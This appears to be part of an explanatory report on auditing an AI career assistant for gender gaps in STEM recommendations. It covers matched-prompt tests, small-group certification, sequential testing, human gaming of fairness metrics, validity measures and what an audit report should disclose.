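The auditor should first check for coding errors, since they are the easiest explanation to test. Someone who cannot see the users' gender should recode a sample of answers from each group. The women's flag would disappear only if the original coder had missed about 47 STEM recommendations among the 759 answers to women marked non-STEM, and none among the answers to men. Rechecking a few hundred answers would probably reveal an error rate that high.

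The next step is to collect more data for the group and analyze it separately from the old data, because a group that stood out for having the lowest of many rates will often have a higher rate in the new data. Chance is very unlikely to explain the women's gap, so the auditor could skip this step for women.

The auditor should then rerun matched prompts, changing only the gender cue, and compare the ratio with 1. The best prompts are real requests from men and women, with identifying details removed, because a model may treat the groups differently only on the kinds of requests that women tend to make.

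The auditor also needs to compare users with similar stated interests. Someone should code those interests from the users' messages before seeing the assistant's answers, since an answer about engineering could make the user seem more technical. The auditor can then compare the men's rate with the women's, adjusted to the men's mix of interests. Together with the matched prompts, this comparison narrows down the cause:

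| Matched prompts | Users with similar interests | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | Gap | The model responds to the gender cue | Change the assistant |
| Gap | No gap | The model responds to the cue, but users rarely give it | Change the assistant anyway |
| No gap | Gap | The model responds to something else, such as writing style, or the coding of interests is too crude | Test other cues and refine the coding |
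| No gap | No gap | Men and women asked for different things | Check how the assistant learns what users want |

"No gap" here should mean that the comparison passes the interval rule. A small persona audit can find no significant difference even when the model does respond to gender.

The auditor should read the advice even if both comparisons show no gap, because the ratio doesn't measure how the assistant words its recommendations. Reading the advice can also suggest a remedy. If the assistant takes "I like helping people" as a reason to suggest nursing but never biomedical engineering, the company could have it ask everyone a follow-up question about technical interests.

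A named person at the company should then decide by a set date whether to change the assistant, and record the reason. Applying Tobia's point about justification, the company should require a better reason to leave the assistant unchanged when the gap is larger. "Our users have different interests" is a good reason only if the comparison of similar users supports it.

After any change, the auditor should repeat the persona audit with new prompts and the usage audit with new users. Both audits should report the rates as well as the ratio. If the men's rate fell from 42% to 38%, the women's ratio would rise from 0.81 to 0.90 without any woman getting better advice.

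### When there is not enough data

Some methods clear a group merely because they found no significant gap. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate a confidence interval for the difference between a group's rate and a target, such as the overall rate, and issue a "certificate of fairness" if the interval contains zero. In their simulations, the interval was more accurate than the usual resampling methods and much faster to compute. But a group can get a certificate simply because there is too little data to detect a gap. In the invented audit, where the overall rate is 38%, nonbinary users taken alone would get one even if the assistant had recommended STEM to only 5 of the 24, half the men's rate.

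Cherian and Candès's method certifies a group only when the data show that its result is within the tolerance, so it rarely certifies small groups. In one of their simulations, it certified about 15% of the subsets that met the standard when it had 100 data points, and 71% when it had 1,600. An auditor using it will often have to report that the data are inconclusive.

An auditor who gets a result of "not enough data" for a group should therefore investigate further. If several groups get this result, the auditor can start with those whose measured ratio is below 0.8. For the nonbinary users, the auditor can read all 24 conversations and run a persona audit in which every persona states a gender. If one answer tells a user that engineering is no place for nonbinary people, the company should fix the problem without waiting for a statistically significant result.

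Meanwhile, the auditor can keep collecting data. If the audit covered one month and each later month brought 24 different nonbinary users, the auditor would need about six months of data for an 80% chance of a significant result at a true ratio of 0.69, or about 13 months at a true ratio of 0.8.

Repeating an ordinary significance test every month would cause false alarms. If the true rates were equal, ten equally spaced checks on the growing data would still produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) recommends sequential tests, which let an auditor check the data continually and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Such a test works like a series of fair bets against the claim that the groups' rates are equal. If the claim is true, an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever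 reaching $20. The auditor can reject the claim whenever the gambler reaches $20, regardless of the number of checks. However, a sequential test usually needs more data than a single test at a fixed date.

If the result is still unclear after a year, the auditor should publish it as unresolved and continue monitoring. Otherwise, a company could get a group cleared by keeping too little data about it.

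### When the flag becomes a target

Raghavan and Kim distinguish between using a selection ratio to judge past decisions and using it to build a model. A court can check what happened to an employer's actual applicants, whereas developers have to guess who will apply and can keep changing the model until it passes for the applicants they expect. They describe developers who test a hiring model for group differences, remove the data that contribute to them, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. They worry that this lowers the developer's legal risk without making the model fairer or showing why the gap arose.

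The developer of a career assistant could do the same by rewriting its hidden instructions, for example to add a token STEM career to every list. Suppose the assistant lists four careers, and on average 30% of the men's and 20% of the women's are in STEM. If it adds "data analyst" to the end of every list, the any-item ratio becomes 1. The share of items in STEM rises to 44% for men and 36% for women, so the ratio of those shares also rises, from 0.67 to 0.82. The first-item ratio doesn't change, which is another reason to use it as the main measure.

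A developer could also choose favorable test prompts. Raghavan and Kim note that a model passes only on a particular set of data, and that a firm worried about one group can add more qualified applicants from it. In a persona audit, a developer could similarly add prompts that make the answer obvious. Suppose an assistant recommends STEM to 40% of male and 28% of female personas who ask an open question, and to 95% of both if they say they love mathematics. The ratio on open questions is 0.70. If a fifth of the prompts mention loving mathematics, the overall ratio rises to 0.81, which is above the four-fifths threshold.

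Developers can inflate the measured ratio without meaning to, by picking the best of several versions. Suppose someone tries ten versions of the instructions, all with a true ratio of 0.75, and tests each on a new sample the size of the invented audit. The best of the ten will typically have a measured ratio of about 0.82 by luck. An auditor should therefore test the chosen version on prompts or users that weren't used to choose it.

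The most direct way to raise the ratio is to adjust the advice by perceived group, such as by telling the assistant to suggest STEM more often to anyone who seems to be a woman. An employer or school that used such an assistant would risk a disparate treatment claim. Women who wanted something else would also get worse advice, as would anyone whose gender the assistant guessed wrongly. A usage audit might show a better ratio, but matched prompts would reveal the adjustment.

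An auditor can also cheat. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two ways to make a system look fair, by adding or dropping sensitive attributes and by searching for a favorable measure. In the invented audit, an auditor could avoid a flag by leaving out the nonbinary users and reporting only the women's ratio of 0.81.

Raghavan and Kim considered having a regulator collect the test data, so that firms could not choose their own. They saw a major obstacle in hiring, where one model takes video interviews as input and another takes questionnaires. That obstacle is much smaller for career assistants, because nearly all of them accept written questions. A regulator or outside auditor could keep a private set of prompts, test every company's assistant with it, and replace it regularly.

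Raghavan and Kim still see some value in developers paying attention to the ratio. Models that are about equally accurate can have very different gaps, and pressure to reduce the gap encourages firms to look for the models with smaller ones. Similarly, a company that can measure the quality of advice could compare several sets of instructions and choose the one with the smallest gap among those that give equally good advice.

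### Accuracy without a correct answer

Raghavan and Kim note that a model that selects applicants at random passes any comparison of selection rates. An assistant that recommended careers at random would pass too. Raghavan and Kim therefore want audits of hiring tools to include three other measures before the tools go into use. Predictive validity is how well the tool predicts an outcome such as job performance, and differential validity is how much that accuracy differs between groups. Subgroup calibration is whether people with the same score have the same average outcomes, regardless of group.

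All three need a known outcome. A developer of a hiring tool usually has one for past employees, but nobody has a list of the careers that users should have chosen. Waiting to see whether users are happy in their jobs would take years and would provide no information about the careers they didn't try. It could also build old discrimination into the measure. If women left engineering because of how colleagues treated them, a model trained on their careers would learn not to recommend engineering. Raghavan and Kim call this problem label bias, and they say that comparing selection rates avoids it because the comparison doesn't use outcomes.

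Differential validity carries over best, if the auditor asks how well the advice fits what each group said it wanted. The auditor could have career counselors rate the fit without seeing the user's gender, then compare the groups' average ratings. The result can depend on how the auditor measures fit, though. In the earlier example of an assistant that treats equally interested men and women alike, 70% of highly interested users of each sex get a STEM recommendation. But among all users who get one, 70% of the men and only 50% of the women are highly interested, because fewer women had a high interest. An auditor should use the first comparison, because the second would make the assistant look less accurate for women even though it follows the same rule for everyone.

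Predictive validity applies here only as a check on the overall quality of advice. The average rating from counselors could show that a company had reduced the gap by making everyone's advice worse. Calibration applies only if the assistant gives scores, such as "92% match". The auditor could then check whether men and women find suggestions with the same score equally useful, although users may prefer suggestions they already had in mind.

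### What the audit must disclose

Raghavan and Kim argue that passing an audit should not protect a firm from later claims, because immunity would give it a reason to manipulate the audit. They also want firms to document and disclose the choices they made in conducting it. For a career assistant, the audit report should include:

- the model's version, the dates of the test, and the hidden instructions or a description of them;
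- who conducted the audit, who paid for it, and whether the company could change the report;
- how the auditor chose the prompts or users, how they identified each user's group, and how many users they could not classify;
- the definition of STEM, the counting rule, and the accuracy of the coding within each group;
- the decision rule and reference group, when the auditor chose them, and any later departures from the plan;
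- the number of people and STEM recommendations in every group, including groups too small for a verdict, with the rates, ratios and intervals;
- every comparison the auditor made, and how many versions of the assistant the company tested before choosing this one;
- what the auditor did about each flag and each result of "not enough data", what they found, and what the company changed.

Publishing all of this information could cause problems. Counts for a group of two or three people might identify them, so the auditor could give those figures only to a regulator and state publicly that the group was too small. Publishing the prompts would let a developer tune the assistant to them, so the auditor can publish a sample with the report and release the rest once a new set has replaced them.
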